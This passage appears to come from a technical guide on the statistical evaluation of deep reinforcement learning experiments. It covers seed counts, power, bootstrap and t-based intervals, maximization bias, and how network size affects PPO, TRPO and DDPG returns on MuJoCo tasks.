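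- The Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores instead of their values, went wrong when the two distributions had different shapes, and more runs made it worse. A version of the t-test applied to ranks had the same fault.
- The permutation test shuffles the labels of the runs and checks how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. It gave too many false positives at very small sample sizes, and the guide advises against it below 10 runs.
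- The bootstrap was the least reliable at small sizes, and the guide advises against it below 50 runs.

These results count against using rank tests here, although textbooks often recommend them for small samples that do not look normal. One architecture may fail occasionally while another does not, and their returns will then have differently shaped distributions. The guide recommends Welch's test, with a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.05 when the distributions look odd. The stricter threshold means more runs are needed to detect the same gap.

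### Why the bootstrap needs more runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. From the five scores of one policy, a program draws five at random with replacement, so some scores may appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the mean of this sample and repeats this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of these means is the bootstrap interval. To compare two policies, the program resamples both and records the difference between their means each time.

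The bootstrap treats the observed runs as if they were the whole population, but five runs represent that population poorly. Drawing five scores from five with replacement gives only 126 possible samples when order is ignored, and no resampled mean can fall outside the range of the observed scores.

The interval is also predictably too narrow. The resampled means have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ SEs, which is 0.89 for five runs. The middle 95% of them covers roughly ± 1.75 SEs, whereas a 95% t-interval covers ± 2.78. For bell-shaped returns, the narrower interval contains the true mean about 85% of the time. Comparing two policies this way, with five runs each, should give a false-positive rate of about 12%, close to the 10% that Colas and colleagues measured on DDPG.

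Ten runs reduce the problem but don't remove it. Peng and colleagues simulated ten-seed data like their own and found that their nominal 95% bootstrap interval covered the true value 90.5% of the time.

Patterson and colleagues nevertheless recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons because it assumes little about the data. The disagreement is mostly about the number of runs. In their PuddleWorld example, the bootstrap failed with ten runs that were all good, and worked with about twenty. Someone with five runs on one task should use the t-based interval and state that it assumes normally distributed returns.

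### What five runs can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. It depends on the number of runs and the size of the gap relative to the SD. The table gives the power of Welch's test at the 5% level, which Colas and colleagues measured on simulated normal returns with equal SDs. The other columns follow from the t-distribution.

| Runs per policy | 95% interval for one mean | Smallest observed gap that is significant | Power if the true gap is 0.5 SD | Power if it is 1 SD | Power if it is 2 SD | True gap detected with 80% power |
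|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 1.24 SD | 1.46 SD | 9% | 27% | 77% | 2.0 SD |
| 10 | ± 0.72 SD | 0.94 SD | 19% | 55% | 99% | 1.3 SD |
| 20 | ± 0.47 SD | 0.64 SD | 34% | 86% | over 99% | 0.9 SD |

By convention, researchers aim for 80% power. With five runs per policy, a comparison reaches that only if the gap between the policies is at least about two SDs. The gap must be at least 1.3 SDs with ten runs and 0.9 SDs with twenty. Detecting a gap of half an SD takes between 50 and 100 runs per policy.

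The observed gap on Ant was 595 points, or 1.24 standard deviations. If that is the true gap, an experiment with five seeds per width would fail to detect it about six times in ten, and one with ten seeds about one time in four.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With five runs per policy and equal SDs, no gap smaller than 1.46 SDs can be significant. If a new policy is truly better by half an SD, every significant advantage will be at least about three times the true one. When researchers mainly publish significant gains, the published gains will be too large.

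Significant results are also wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose half of all proposed architectures have a true advantage of 1 SD and the rest have none. With five runs, a test detects 27% of the real advantages and wrongly finds one in 5% of the other architectures, so about 16% of the significant results are false. If only one proposal in ten has a real advantage, more than 60% are false. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which the error rate for results with a p-value of 0.05 was as high as 26%.

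The opposite error is to conclude from a non-significant difference that a small policy "matches" a large one. Suppose that a 764-parameter policy and an MLP-64 do not differ significantly over five seeds each. The 95% interval still extends about 1.46 SDs on either side of the measured difference, so the small policy could be worse by more than an SD. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, list this error among the common misreadings of significance tests. To support a claim of equality, the whole interval has to lie inside a margin that the researcher considers unimportant. For a margin of half an SD, that takes at least 32 runs per policy, even if the two measured means are identical.

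The calculation can also help plan an experiment. In the 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues compared two kinds of exploration noise in DDPG on HalfCheetah. With five runs each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, the SDs were 1,341 and 990, and the p-value was 0.1. A power calculation showed that a one-sided test would miss a difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs, but only 19% of the time with ten. With ten runs each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0037, although a two-sided test using its means and SDs gives about 0.01.

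This kind of planning depends on an accurate estimate of the SD. The SD of five runs is too small by 6% on average, and often by far more. In one example from the same paper, a pilot study that underestimated the SD by 40% led to a plan for 7 runs per algorithm when 17 were needed. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, which may be as many as the main experiment needs for a small policy.

Starting with five seeds and adding five more if the result is not significant raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%, because a false positive can occur in either test. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by using the first batch only to estimate the SD.

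More runs are usually feasible for small policies in MuJoCo. Peng and colleagues did their MuJoCo training on two CPU cores without a GPU. Testing several network sizes also adds some statistical power. Five widths with five seeds each give 25 runs per architecture. If one architecture is ahead by about the same amount at every width, averaging over the widths gives 80% power to detect an advantage of 0.8 SD. With only one width and five seeds per architecture, the advantage must be 2 SDs to be detected with the same power.

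### Winning six tasks out of eight

Papers often summarise a comparison by the number of tasks on which the new policy has the higher mean. If two policies are equally good on all eight tasks of a benchmark, each task is a coin toss, and the probability that the new one wins at least six is

$$\frac{28 + 8 + 1}{256} = 14.5\%.$$

The probability that either policy wins at least six is twice that, 29%. The probability that the new policy wins seven or more is 3.5%. More seeds do not change these figures, because equally good policies still split the wins at random.

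A count of wins also ignores their size. Peng and colleagues' algorithm beat PPO on six of eight tasks, which by itself proves little. But on HalfCheetah its mean return was 7,099 (SD 645) against PPO's 1,864 (SD 78), a difference too large to attribute reasonably to chance.

Testing each task separately creates a different problem, multiple comparisons. With eight tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so here it becomes 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. With five runs per policy, the observed gap then has to be about 2.3 SDs to be statistically significant, instead of 1.46.

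The correction also applies to Ant, which had the largest $t$ of the eight tasks on which Peng and colleagues compared the two widths. Its p-value of 0.013 would be significant if Ant had been the only task of interest from the start, but it is above the corrected threshold. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that widening PPO's networks hurts performance on Ant, and a new set of runs on that task alone would be a proper test.

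Patterson and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by making fewer comparisons. In a matched-size study, that means naming one main comparison before training begins, such as the new policy against the matched MLP, and treating the others as exploratory.

### Picking the best of five sizes

A researcher who trains a new policy at five sizes will naturally want to report the best one. Suppose that all five sizes are in truth equally good. Each five-seed mean then differs from the true mean by a random error with a spread of one SE, and the largest of five such errors averages 1.16 SEs. Since an SE is 0.45 SDs with five runs, the winner's mean is too high by

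$$1.16 \times 0.45 \approx 0.52 \text{ SDs}$$

on average. If the SD is 500, as it roughly is for PPO on Ant-v5, picking the best size adds about 260 points that a new set of seeds would not reproduce. The inflation is smaller when the sizes really differ, because the best one then wins partly on merit. Ten seeds per size reduce it to 0.37 SDs.

Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. It grows with the number of settings tried, so a researcher can raise the reported score by running a larger sweep without improving the policy. The bias distorts the comparison most when the new policy gets five sizes and the baseline only one. Giving both architectures the same number of settings makes the two biases roughly equal, so they mostly cancel in the difference, though each reported mean is still too high.

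A cleaner remedy is to use one set of seeds to choose the size and report results only from a new set. The resulting mean is unbiased for the chosen size, but it tends to understate how well the architecture could do at its best size, because the first set of runs may have led to the wrong choice.

Patterson and colleagues propose a refinement that also covers the uncertainty in choosing the best size. A program resamples the runs of every size, picks the best size, records its mean, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recorded means shows how much the result depends on which size happened to come out best. Because this is a form of bootstrap, it needs more than five runs per size, and they suggest about ten.

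### Seeds that look paired

Some papers train both policies with seeds 1 to 5 and analyse the five differences, one per seed, as matched pairs. A paired t-test is useful when something makes both members of a pair score high or low together. If the correlation between the two scores is $\rho$ and both policies have the SD $s$, the standard error of the mean difference is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

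which is smaller than the unpaired value whenever $\rho$ is positive. Patterson and colleagues recommend paired comparisons for this reason. Colas and colleagues, by contrast, treat the runs of two algorithms as unpaired.

Which view is right depends on what the seed controls. Networks of different sizes do not share initial weights, and the same seed may not give them the same start states either. Patterson and colleagues describe a program that uses one random generator for everything. Initializing the larger network uses more random numbers, so the generator is in a different state when the environment samples a starting position, and the two agents begin in different places. With separate generators for the agent and the environment, each pair shares its start states.

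In the MuJoCo tasks, that shared part is small because every episode starts from nearly the same pose, so the correlation is probably near zero.

If the paired runs are uncorrelated, pairing weakens the test. Five pairs leave four degrees of freedom instead of about eight, which raises the threshold for $t$ from 2.31 to 2.78. The paired interval is narrower than the unpaired one only if the correlation exceeds about 0.31. Pairing unrelated runs does not raise the false-positive rate, so a significant result is still valid.

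### Combining several tasks

Agarwal and colleagues developed their recommendations for benchmarks with many tasks and three to ten runs per task. Their main measure is the interquartile mean (IQM). To compute it, they rescale every score so that the tasks are comparable, pool the runs from all tasks, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. With eight tasks and five seeds, the IQM is the mean of the middle 20 of 40 scores.

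The mean across tasks can depend heavily on a single task. Peng and colleagues reported an average improvement of 49.5% over PPO on eight tasks, but HalfCheetah's 281% improvement accounted for 35 of those points. The middle four tasks improved by about 17% on average. The median across tasks resists such outliers but is noisy, since it depends on the scores of only one or two tasks. Agarwal and colleagues tested the sensitivity of the median and the interquartile mean (IQM) by taking two sets of runs from the same algorithm and raising one set's scores by a fixed percentage. With the median, detecting a 25% gain reliably took 25 runs per game and detecting a 10% gain took 100. The IQM required far fewer.

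They compute an interval for the IQM with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task, keeping the original number of runs per task, and recomputes the IQM each time. This works better than a bootstrap on one task because the IQM uses the runs from all tasks. They tested it on 26 Atari games with 200 runs of one algorithm, drawing small sets of runs and counting how often the interval contained the IQM of all 200. With ten runs per game, the 95% intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

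That check used 260 scores at ten runs per game. A typical MuJoCo comparison has five to eight tasks, so five seeds give only 25 to 40 scores, and the interval is less trustworthy. Peng and colleagues found 90.5% coverage for a procedure of this kind with ten seeds per task. Scores are also harder to put on a common scale. Atari researchers can set a random player to 0 and a human to 1, and scores in the DeepMind Control Suite have a maximum of 1,000. HalfCheetah has no natural maximum, so researchers have to choose reference scores, and their choice affects how much each task counts.

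The stratified interval is also limited because it resamples runs but keeps the tasks fixed. It shows whether a gain on these eight tasks would hold with new seeds, but not how the policy would perform on other tasks.

On a single task with five runs, neither the stratified bootstrap nor the IQM adds much. The stratified bootstrap becomes the ordinary bootstrap, with the same problems at that sample size, and the IQM averages only the middle two or three scores. Patterson and colleagues object to using the IQM on a single task even with more runs. Some of their DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, and others flew away from the landing site in a simulated lander. The IQM would discard such runs as outliers, although a user would want to know about them. Similarly, if one of five Walker2d policies never learns to stand, the IQM excludes its score.

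Agarwal and colleagues also propose the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one policy beats a random run of the other. For one task, it can be calculated by comparing each of one policy's five runs with each of the other's, which gives 25 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same ten runs, and one unlucky seed affects five of them.

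## How many seeds papers run, and what changes when only the seed changes

With five runs per policy, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about two standard deviations. How much this limits published work depends on how many runs researchers use and how much returns vary between runs of the same policy.

### Counts of runs in published work

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind seven well-known papers from 2015 to 2017. The TRPO and DDPG papers used five, as did a benchmark study of continuous-control algorithms. The PPO paper used between three and nine, and the interpolated policy gradient paper used three. The A3C paper averaged only its top five runs, and the ACKTR paper averaged only its top two or three.

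Averaging only the best runs raises the reported score even when the policy has not improved. If returns are normally distributed, the best two of five runs are expected to average 0.83 standard deviations (SD) above the true mean, and the best three 0.55 SD above it. With an SD of 500 points, those gains are about 410 and 280 points. The selected runs also vary less than the full set, so the result looks more reliable.

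Other counts are similarly low. *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, by Mania, Guy and Recht, cited 15 papers as examples of the common practice of using fewer than ten seeds. Agarwal and colleagues counted the runs in 18 papers that used Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Six papers used three runs, nine used five, two used ten and one used twenty. Papers usually use few runs because of the computing time required. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

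Some recent work on continuous control uses ten seeds. Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) did so in *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, which compares a new algorithm with PPO and TRPO on MuJoCo tasks. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) also used ten for the main results in *CRAX*, as did Peng and colleagues for their PPO runs on Ant. Ghugare and colleagues (2026) still used five to compare a repeated block of weights with ordinary networks.

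These papers differ in what they report alongside the mean. The last column of the table shows the number that would follow the ± sign if the SD between runs were 500 in every case.

| Paper | Runs | Meaning of ± | Printed value if the SD is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues, 2017 | 5 | SE | 224 |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | SD | 500 |
| Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | 2 SE | 316 |
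| Tomilin and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | 95% CI | about 358 |

The experiment with the fewest runs has the smallest number because that number is an SE, the narrowest of these measures. With ten runs, a band of two SEs on either side of the mean is slightly narrower than a 95% interval and covers the true mean about 92% of the time.

A baseline's score can come from fewer runs than the score of the method it is compared with, especially when researchers copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper. Agarwal and colleagues note that the original scores of Rainbow, a standard Atari algorithm, came from a single run per game. Mania and colleagues took their competitors' scores from papers that had used three, five or six seeds. They argued that published scores are hard to reproduce and so show earlier methods at their best.

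Copied scores can also come from a different evaluation rule than the paper's own. Gao, Ju and colleagues took their PPO baseline from Tianshou, a code library whose published benchmarks give the highest test return reached within a million steps. They averaged the last five evaluations instead, which gives lower numbers, and ran PPO themselves under that rule.

### Splitting ten identical runs into two groups

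Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues first reported the best-known seed experiment in a 2017 workshop paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. They had noticed that some code libraries include a routine that searches for the best random seed, and they asked whether the choice of seeds alone could make a baseline look significantly worse or a new method significantly better.

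In a workshop paper, Islam and colleagues tuned TRPO and trained it ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves were clearly separated, and a t-test gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the workshop paper, reprinted the result, and it became a standard argument for running more seeds.

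The plot shows that two averages of five runs can differ visibly even when the algorithm is the same. But the p-value makes the difference look rarer than it can be. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a random division would produce even the most uneven split at least 0.8% of the time. The printed p-value is five times smaller than that.

The procedure probably explains the discrepancy. In a footnote, Islam and colleagues describe the figures as an average of t-tests across all of training. A single test on ten scores could not have produced both figures, because $t = 9.09$ would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Averaging $t$ and $p$ separately over many points of the learning curves could produce such a mismatch. An average of p-values is also not a p-value.

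A test over whole curves also risks counting the same evidence many times. A run that is ahead at iteration 1,000 is usually still ahead at iteration 1,001, so the second measurement adds almost nothing. If a test treats $T$ nearly identical points from each run as independent, $t$ grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{T}$, so an insignificant $t$ of 1 becomes 9 with 81 points per run. Test episodes from one run have the same problem, and Islam and colleagues used such episodes to test for differences between network sizes. A sound test needs one number per run, such as its final return or its average over training.

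The HalfCheetah result was also the more striking of two for TRPO. The same experiment on Hopper gave $t = 2.22$ and $p = 0.18$, which is not significant. The same paper also split ten DDPG runs on each task and plotted the curves. If each of four such splits had a 5% chance of looking significant, at least one would do so 19% of the time. The DDPG example by Colas and colleagues is better evidence because it used one score per run.

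In practice, changing "only the seed" means repeating the training and letting every uncontrolled source of randomness vary. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER, an Atari algorithm, twice with the same 100 seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because GPU calculations are not fully repeatable. This is a further reason not to treat runs with the same seed as matched pairs.

### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

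A split of ten runs shows that averages can differ but says little about how quickly the uncertainty shrinks with more runs. Tomilin and colleagues measured this on CRAX, a set of MuJoCo tasks for safe reinforcement learning that run on a GPU. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent has to earn reward while keeping a second signal, the cost, below a limit. For example, a walker has to move forward without stepping into hazard zones.

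They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps. This was feasible because one PPO run on a simple task took about 13 minutes. For each algorithm and task, they calculated the 95% CI of the final score at different numbers of seeds and expressed its half-width as a percentage of the mean. They then averaged these percentages over the algorithms and over reward and cost.

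| Seeds | Average half-width of the 95% CI |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With two seeds, the average interval therefore runs from almost zero to almost twice the mean. Spider Lift, where a six-legged body has to walk with two feet off the ground, inflates this average with a half-width of 382% of the mean. The other seven tasks must have averaged about 48%. These figures are only a rough guide to the uncertainty of returns because they also include cost, which can be close to zero and so produce very large percentages.

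Even so, they agree fairly well with an older experiment on ordinary MuJoCo tasks. Henderson and colleagues published bootstrap intervals from five runs of four algorithms on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. The half-widths of these intervals averaged 25% of the mean. On Hopper, the half-width was 4% for TRPO and 54% for DDPG, so the spread depends on the algorithm as well as the task. Bootstrap intervals are too narrow with five runs, and t-based intervals would have been about 1.6 times as wide.

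Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth bring little benefit on most tasks, although they use ten. That is reasonable if the goal is a rough idea of a score. If the spread stays the same, the half-width should fall from 22% at five seeds to about 13% at ten and 9% at twenty, a small change compared with the drop from 90%. But someone comparing two policies gains a lot by going from five seeds to ten, because this doubles the chance of detecting a gap of one SD.

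At ten seeds, the half-width of the interval was about 5% on the two easiest tasks but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% at twenty seeds. Doubling the number of runs would normally narrow the interval by about a third, but not when the spread grows as runs are added. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy.

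On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at twenty. The three runs happened to give similar returns, and later runs gave different ones. If returns were normally distributed and the intervals t-based, this would happen to a single algorithm on about 3 or 4% of tasks. It happened on two of the eight tasks, after averaging over all the algorithms. Occasional failed runs are a plausible explanation. If one run in ten fails, three runs include no failure 73% of the time.

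### A hundred seeds of a simple method

Many more runs make it possible to count failures. Mania and colleagues did this in 2018 with augmented random search, a simplified evolution strategy that trains linear policies. It tests each random perturbation by both adding it to the weights and subtracting it, and divides each step by the standard deviation of the collected returns. The full version also rescales the observations and ignores the least useful perturbations.

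They began with the usual evaluation of the time: they drew three seeds, tried a grid of settings on them, and chose the settings that reached a target return in the fewest episodes. By this measure, the method matched or beat the best published results. On Hopper it needed 1,973 episodes on average to reach the target, compared with 10,000 for TRPO.

Then they kept the chosen settings and ran 100 new seeds on each of six MuJoCo tasks. The method trained a good policy about 70% of the time, except on Walker2d, where it succeeded 20% of the time. Some of the unsuccessful runs were slow and would have reached a high return with more training, while others had settled into a poor way of moving. On Humanoid, the slower seeds produced policies that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion.

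If 70% of seeds succeed, a sample of three would contain no failures 34% of the time, and a sample of five 17% of the time.

On Walker2d, the best version of the method reached its target after an average of 24,000 episodes in the three-seed evaluation, so all three runs must have reached it. If success means roughly the same thing in both evaluations, a 20% success rate would produce three successes out of three only 0.8% of the time. The researchers had chosen the settings on those same three seeds, so maximization bias is the likely explanation. Mania and colleagues warn that tuning can artificially improve a method's apparent efficiency, and they recommend separate problem instances for tuning and evaluation.

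The failure rates in this study are for random search with linear policies and can't be transferred to an MLP trained with PPO or SAC. Even the ranking of tasks by sensitivity to the seed may change. HalfCheetah was the least sensitive task in this study, but the two groups of TRPO runs differed most clearly on it.

### Why returns fall into clusters

The poor gaits on Humanoid are local optima, meaning that any small change makes them worse even though a very different gait would score much higher. Runs that settle into different local optima end with very different returns, so a histogram of the final returns has two or more peaks.

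Hopper's reward explains how this happens. It includes a bonus of 1 per step for staying up, so standing still for a full episode earns about 1,000, and hopping at 2 metres per second earns about 3,000. Suppose a policy has learned to stand and its exploration noise produces a clumsy hop at half a metre per second. The hop earns 1.5 points per step, but if the policy falls after 100 steps, the episode earns only 150. Training then moves the policy back towards standing. Hopping at that speed earns more than standing only if it lasts at least 667 steps. As the noise shrinks during training, the policy may stop hopping.

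One run may find a stable hop early, while another never does. Henderson and colleagues saw DDPG fail to find one on Hopper, where it instead learned to survive to the end of the episode for about 1,000 points. Over five runs, DDPG's mean return was 1,632, with an interval from 607 to 2,370, a range that covers policies that fall early, stand or hop.

Swimmer, in which a jointed body moves through a water-like fluid, has a similar problem even though the body can't fall. According to Henderson and colleagues, the body can curl up and flail without swimming, which gives a return of about 130. A learning curve that rises to 130 and levels off looks like successful training, and only a video shows the problem. The linear policies of Mania and colleagues reached 365 on the same version of the task.

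TRPO averaged 214 on Swimmer over five runs. Three runs at 130 and two at 340 would give that mean with no run close to it. PPO averaged 107 with an interval from 101 to 118. That whole interval lies below the return of a body that has curled up, although an interval this narrow usually suggests reliable training.

Clusters are common outside MuJoCo too. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the scores of 100 runs on each of 26 Atari games, and for most games the distribution was lopsided, had extreme values on one side, or had several peaks.

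Changing only the seeds can have a large effect on a five-run comparison. Suppose that 70% of a policy's runs end at 3,000 and the rest at 1,000. The true mean is 2,400 and the SD is about 920. Each additional run that ends at 3,000 instead of 1,000 raises a five-run mean by 400 points. The means of two sets of five runs of this same policy will differ by 800 points or more about 30% of the time.

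A mean also combines two effects that a designer would want to separate. A new architecture may raise the score of successful runs, or it may only make failures rarer. For example, a policy that scores 3,000 in 80% of runs and 1,000 in the rest has the same mean as one that always scores 2,600. Someone who can train ten times and keep the best result would choose the first policy, while someone who can train only once might prefer the second.

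Five runs are far too few to support claims about reliability. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 90% one with 80% power takes about 60 runs per policy.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a plot, called a performance profile, that keeps the clusters visible. For $N$ runs with scores $x_1, \dots, x_N$ on one task, it shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_n > \tau],$$

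where $\mathbf{1}[x_n > \tau]$ is 1 if the run exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. For the invented Hopper policy, the curve would start at 100%, drop to 70% at a threshold of 1,000, stay flat, and fall to zero at 3,000. With only five runs the curve moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so it can reveal two clusters but can't measure their sizes accurately. Agarwal and colleagues pool runs from many tasks to make the steps smaller.

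### Rechecking published improvements

If a few runs can mislead this easily, some published improvements should weaken under more careful analysis. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on several benchmarks, using individual scores they obtained from the original researchers or produced themselves.

Their continuous-control case is the DeepMind Control Suite. Papers at the time compared algorithms on six of its tasks, after 100,000 and 500,000 steps, and claimed progress when the mean score was higher on each task. The reanalysis covered nine algorithms, all but one of which had been presented as an improvement on at least one of the others. One of the nine, CURL-D2RL, added a deep, densely connected network to an existing algorithm, so the set included a claim about architecture.

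Agarwal and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for most of the algorithms with the stratified bootstrap. Three algorithms had no individual scores available, so their intervals came from a formula based on the t-distribution. The intervals for the mean overlapped heavily for most algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the scores 200,000 times and ranked the algorithms each time. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have improved on, and none was consistently ahead on all six tasks.

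The evidence supports the conclusion that the published runs do not establish many of the reported improvements. Agarwal and colleagues go further and conclude that these improvements are spurious, but overlapping intervals can hide a real difference. In their own Atari results, the advantage of an algorithm called SPR over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real. Some of the improvements in the control suite may also be real.

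"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimates the probability of improvement for each claim that one algorithm beat another on Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests whether agents cope with new levels. For many claims it was only 50 to 70%, where 50% means that neither algorithm is more likely to score higher. For UCB-DrAC and PLR it was 40 to 50%, so the supposedly better algorithm was, if anything, slightly worse.

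The most direct test of seed effects used the Atari 100k benchmark. The reported scores for the SUNRISE algorithm came from trying eight settings on each game, with three runs of each, and keeping the best. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to the baseline, DER, but varied a dummy setting that changed nothing, so the eight "settings" differed only in their seeds. Choosing the best of them reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported advantage over DER. An effect of this size is expected, because when returns are bell-shaped, the best of eight three-run means lies on average 0.8 single-run standard deviations above the true mean.

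Using few runs can also bias a summary score. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median score across games depends on the number of runs averaged for each game. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, on a scale where human performance is 1. That difference is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 improvement over its predecessor. The size and direction of the bias vary between algorithms, so it may not cancel when two policies are compared using the same number of runs.

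## Experiments that change only the network size

Every matched-size comparison involves resizing an ordinary network, which can change that network's return. Several groups have measured this effect by resizing a standard actor or critic and keeping every other setting fixed. The results differ by algorithm and depend heavily on whether the actor or the critic is resized.

### A policy 25 times as large

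In 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained several algorithms with three policy networks and left the critic and all training settings at their defaults. The networks were the MLP-64, one with layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, and one with layers of 400 and 300 units. On Hopper, they have 5,123, 7,603 and 126,003 parameters. The table gives the mean return and SE over five runs of two million steps, with their results for the original TRPO code.

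| Algorithm | Task | 64, 64 | 100, 50, 25 | 400, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Hopper | 2790 ± 62 | 2592 ± 196 | 61 ± 33 |
| PPO | HalfCheetah | 2201 ± 323 | 1314 ± 340 | −1180 ± 444 |
| TRPO | Hopper | 2674 ± 227 | 3110 ± 78 | 2980 ± 35 |
| TRPO | HalfCheetah | 1939 ± 140 | 2151 ± 27 | 1791 ± 224 |
| DDPG | Hopper | 1632 ± 459 | 2142 ± 436 | 1419 ± 313 |
| DDPG | HalfCheetah | 4198 ± 606 | 5600 ± 601 | 5579 ± 354 |

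PPO stopped working with the largest policy. Hopper gives a bonus of 1 per step, so a return of 61 means the robot usually fell within about 60 steps. Welch's test gives $t$ ≈ 39 for the drop on Hopper and 6.2 for HalfCheetah, so chance can't explain either drop.

TRPO and DDPG show no such collapse. In four comparisons between the MLP-64 and the largest policy, neither algorithm's returns differ significantly. The biggest difference is DDPG's gain of 1,381 points on HalfCheetah (p ≈ 0.09). Five runs are too few to tell whether DDPG does better with a larger policy, but they are enough to rule out a failure like PPO's.

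When Henderson and colleagues resized only the critic, PPO scored 2704 ± 37 on Hopper with the 400-300 critic, about the same as with the default, so its problem was specific to the actor. ACKTR, an algorithm that limits its steps in a way similar to TRPO, showed no visible harm from a 400-300 policy, but a 400-300 critic cut its return from 1930 ± 185 to 152 ± 47 on Hopper and from 3018 ± 386 to 518 ± 632 on HalfCheetah.

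Some of the DDPG results are probably copying errors. A mean of 1,419 on Hopper and a result of 5600 ± 601 on HalfCheetah both appear in the policy table and again in the critic table, under different network shapes. The PPO results for the resized policy and the resized critic do not overlap in this way.

### Why the larger policy took larger steps

In a footnote, Henderson and colleagues report that the 400-300 policy's updates had a KL divergence 33.52 times as high, on average, as the MLP-64's. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the two distributions are the policy's choice of actions before and after an update. For a Gaussian policy whose spread $\sigma_i$ stays the same, the divergence in a given situation is

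$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left(\mu_i^{\text{new}} - \mu_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The divergence grows with the square of the change in the mean action, so a 33.5-fold increase means that the mean action moves about $\sqrt{33.5} \approx 5.8$ times as far in one update.

More weights produce a bigger move because PPO implementations normally use the Adam optimiser, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Each motor's mean is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, and Adam moves each of those weights in the direction that pushes the sum the same way, so their effects add up. With 300 units instead of 64, the mean moves about 4.7 times as far if the units are about equally active, and the KL divergence rises by a factor of $4.7^2$, or 22. This rough estimate covers only the last layer, and it is already close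 to the measured 33.5.

Large steps are a problem for PPO because it learns from experience that the previous policy collected, and its estimates of which actions turned out well hold only for policies close to that one. TRPO puts a hard limit on this same KL divergence, so a larger network can't move further than a small one. PPO's clipped objective is a weaker limit. It stops rewarding further change once an action's probability has changed by more than a set amount, often 20%, but it does not pull the policy back. A policy that overshoots then collects poor experience, and the next update learns from that. DDPG trains on stored steps from many past policies, so it does not rely on small updates in the same way.

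Henderson and colleagues suggested that a large PPO policy might need a different learning rate or clipping range, but they did not test this because they varied one setting at a time. They measured larger updates alongside the collapse, and the mechanism makes a causal link likely.

### How small can an actor get?

For a new policy smaller than the MLP-64, the relevant experiments are those that shrink the network. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* describes a search for the smallest actor that still solves each task. It covers DDPG, SAC, PPO and TD3, with six seeds per setting and hidden layers from 1 to 400 units wide.

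Networks of the published sizes set a target return for each task. A binary search then shrank the actor and critic together to find the smallest size that came within 10% of the target. A second binary search kept the critic at that size and shrank only the actor. This order matters because the reported reduction is measured relative to the network that the first search had already shrunk.

The headline result is an average cut of 77% in the number of actor weights, and up to 99%, over nine tasks. The results table covers only eight of them, in 23 combinations of algorithm and task, and the average cut there is 73%. The ninth task is presumably a toy problem in which the best action equals the observation, so a single unit can solve it. Including it raises the average to 77%.

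The toy problem illustrates the paper's explanation well. A one-unit actor never learned the task when its critic also had one unit, but it learned reliably when the critic had two hidden layers of 16 units. The one-unit actor could therefore represent the solution, but it needed a more accurate critic to learn it.

HalfCheetah is the most useful benchmark for judging an MLP-18. The table shows the mean return for the published sizes, the smallest shared size, and the smallest actor paired with a width-64 critic.

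| Algorithm | Published size | Both networks 64, 64 | Actor 32, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 7,026 | 7,450 | 8,274 |
| TD3 | 8,862 | 8,315 | 8,145 |
| SAC | 11,555 | 10,180 | 9,619 |
| PPO | 3,395 | 3,395 | 3,089 |

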